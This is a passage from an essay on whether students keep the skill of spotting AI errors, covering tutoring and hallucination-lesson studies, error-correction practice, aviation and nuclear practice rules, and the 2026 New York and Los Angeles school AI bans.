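A student can become more suspicious of AI without getting better at finding its errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 10 of 20 errors and wrongly rejects 49 of 980 correct readings. If a warning made her object on weaker evidence, she might catch 16 errors but also reject about 207 correct readings, with no change in her ability to tell errors from correct readings. A trial that counted only the errors caught would make the warning look successful.

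The simplest approach is to warn pupils that the tutor can be wrong. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were learning to solve pairs of equations with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*). Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages. The warned pupils asked for more hints (1.09 per step, against 0.75), but made about as many errors and took about as long as the others.

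Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning made pupils more aware of their own uncertainty, but it is odd that more cautious pupils would ask an unreliable tutor for more advice. The experiment could not test whether pupils would spot errors, because the researchers had written all of Maddox's hints in advance and none contained a mistake.

A lesson can explain when and why a chatbot goes wrong. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Grace Li, Liu and colleagues taught a two-and-a-half-hour class on hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up, and followed 19 high-school students on a summer course. All 19 already agreed that chatbots can be wrong. Before and after the class, the students answered questions about recent news and collected ten sources for a debate, with access to a chatbot and the rest of the internet.

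The number of students who accepted a chatbot's answer to a news question without checking it fell from nine to one. The number who handed in sources that did not exist fell only from seven to four, and three of those four had checked their answers to the news questions. Grace Li and colleagues think much of the difference arises because looking up a concert date takes one search, while checking ten links is tedious.

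Feedback may explain the rest. Between the two rounds, the students learned the correct answers to the news questions, but nobody told them whether their links worked. One student switched to Google because the chatbot had "lied to me" the first time. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people stopped siding with an unreliable chatbot only when they learned the right answers. The study had no comparison group, so feedback alone might have produced the whole improvement.

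These students did hand in fewer errors, so they gained more than extra caution. But they did so mostly by checking another source, not by spotting mistakes in the chatbot's text. That is a good habit where a reliable source exists, but a radiologist can't look up whether a particular patient's scan shows a bleed.

The wording of a chatbot's answers matters too. In the same study, students checked 3 of 16 answers that the chatbot stated flatly, but 6 of 10 that came with a mention of its limits or advice to look elsewhere. The constantly uncertain chatbot that Tiffany Li and colleagues tested led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. Hedging every answer can make users more cautious, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. Hedging would be more useful if a chatbot reserved it for doubtful answers, which requires its uncertainty to be a good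 guide to its errors.

Tiffany Li and colleagues found that shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but not other kinds, and only while the replies were short. Learners did not consult other sources more often.

Evidence from outside schools gives some reason to doubt that lessons and warnings work. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even in experts.

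### Studying wrong solutions

Pupils can also practise by correcting mistakes. A teacher might show a solution in which 2(x + 3) = 14 becomes 2x + 3 = 14 and ask the class to find and explain the mistake. This looks more like an overseer's work than anything else in an ordinary maths lesson. Nagashima and colleagues cite algebra research by Booth and colleagues (2013) as evidence that correcting wrong solutions can give students a deeper understanding than studying only correct ones.

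That evidence concerns understanding rather than error detection. Deeper understanding should help with detection, since people who know a subject better tend to catch more errors in it. But a pupil given a solution labelled "wrong" already knows it contains an error, as the programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions. To practise deciding whether to doubt a solution, she would need an unlabelled mixture of right and wrong ones, and a mark that counts both the correct solutions she rejects and the errors she misses.

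The share of wrong solutions also matters. If half are wrong, pupils will learn to expect errors everywhere, and if only one in fifty is wrong, a class will hardly ever see one. A teacher could start with many errors and then use fewer. She could also use real chatbot mistakes, which may differ from the ones fourteen-year-olds make, though she would have to keep replacing them as the models improve.

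### Rules that force people to practise

Airlines and nuclear plants make practice mandatory. The *Pilot qualification* rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly, or in an advanced simulator, within the previous 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more while a check pilot observes, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach.

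The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* section sets stricter rules for reactor operators. An operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who misses the minimum needs 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take a practical test every year and a written exam as part of a training programme that lasts no more than two years.

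Operators must also rehearse failures. Each year they practise events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, using a simulator where necessary. Every two years, where relevant to the plant's design, they also practise responding to a faulty automatic control system and failed nuclear instruments. These rehearsals give operators experience of events that, in some cases, they might not encounter in decades of work. Overseers of very reliable AI will likewise see real errors too rarely to learn from them.

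Haslbeck and Hörmann found that recent practice is associated with better hand-flying, but that doesn't show that three landings or seven shifts is the right amount. The pilots' rule also doesn't require them to switch the automation off, or cover navigating without a flight computer, the skill that had faded most among Casner's pilots. According to Gan and Gan, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to know how often pilots did so.

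A school could adopt most of these measures. Lessons without AI would guarantee a minimum of practice, closed-book exams would show who had fallen behind, and AI answers with planted errors would take the place of the simulated failures. Exams would be the easiest to adopt because most schools already have them, but AI users in the Chinese county fell behind despite monthly closed-book exams.

The nuclear regulator can require an operator who fails a test to complete more training before returning to work, whereas a pupil who fails a test on fractions usually moves on to algebra with everyone else. Schools would need time both for the practice and for helping pupils catch up. The AI users in China saved two to three hours of homework a week, and replacing all of that with supervised work would fill three or four 45-minute lessons a week. A supervised homework hour could replace some of it,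 and some of the lost homework was not worth doing.

Practice rules in these industries also preserve skills people already have, whereas pupils are still learning theirs and need far more than a few sessions a quarter.

### The New York and Los Angeles bans

New York City announced restrictions on AI in its public schools on 2 September 2026. They cover nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the city's total, for one school year, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids* (2026) reports that pupils up to eighth grade may not use generative AI in school and that the city has banned companion chatbots in every grade. High-school students keep limited access and will have lessons twice a year on thinking critically about AI, according to 6sqft's *NYC announces one-year ban on generative AI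 for public school students* (2026).

Los Angeles acted in the same week and included all grades. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that software now blocks generative AI tools on the laptops and tablets the district gives students. The idea is spreading. *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Axios, 2026) describes Chicago school board candidates who are signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

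*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, but were moving towards allowing it by the summer of 2023.

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", and compared AI to a stove that a six-year-old is too young to use safely. In the press conference transcript from the New York City Mayor's Office (2026), he added that he had yet to see a study showing benefits for elementary or middle-school pupils, except for research funded by companies with a stake. The Tennessee trial, released two weeks earlier, tested middle-school pupils with funding from one private foundation, two Canadian research councils and a university-based research network. However, the benefits it found were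 so small and uncertain that they hardly refute his claim.

The argument for starting a ban with younger pupils is that they have more basic skills still to learn, and so more to lose if they never learn them. In the Chinese records, AI users in grades 7 to 9 lost more than those in grades 10 to 12. A ban is also easy for a teacher to explain, and it protects the hours when she can see who is doing the work.

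Bans on AI are hard to enforce. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, notes that companies are building AI into so many of the digital tools students use that it is very hard to shut out. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that pupils can still use chatbots at home on their own devices. This is a serious objection, because most of the loss in the Chinese county was among students who seemed to be outsourcing their homework. A ban on school devices does not address that unless teachers also set less homework or stop counting it toward marks.

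New York's moratorium could even leave pupils with the worse kind of AI. It presumably rules out a guided tutor like NUMI in grades 6 to 8, where a teacher could supervise its use, but those pupils can still get complete answers from a chatbot in the evening.

Critics also worry that pupils will reach adulthood without having practised with AI. Ross argues that schools must teach when to use it and which thinking to keep for oneself. Future overseers will need to know how AI systems fail, but using AI doesn't seem to teach this. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many hidden faults Dissanayake's programmers fixed. PISA also found no average link between lessons in judging AI output and science scores. A ten-year-old who waits a year probably loses little, because chatbots will be different by the time she is eighteen. A seventeen-year-old about to start work would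 lose more, so on this point New York's exemption for high schools makes more sense than Los Angeles's ban for everyone.

Schools can also teach pupils to check AI without letting them use it. A teacher can print out a chatbot's answer and ask the class what, if anything, is wrong with it.

### Testing for error detection later

None of the trials with AI measured whether people caught more errors a week or more afterwards. The Tennessee trial tested pupils a week later, but only on solving problems. The trials of the hallucination lesson and the chatbot with shorter replies tested people on actual errors, but only immediately after the lesson or while they were using the chatbot. New York and Los Angeles introduced their bans without a comparison group.

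The researchers in Tennessee could have tested this by adding just two items to the delayed test, one showing a correct solution and one a faulty solution, and asking pupils whether each was right. If about half of the pupils normally caught the fault, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3.5 percentage points. It would also show whether pupils had started rejecting correct work. The hallucination lesson had only 19 students, so a single student could move its result by about five percentage points.

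New York City will have a similar opportunity when its moratorium ends. It could let a randomly chosen half of its schools bring AI back a year before the others, then give pupils in both halves the same solutions to check.
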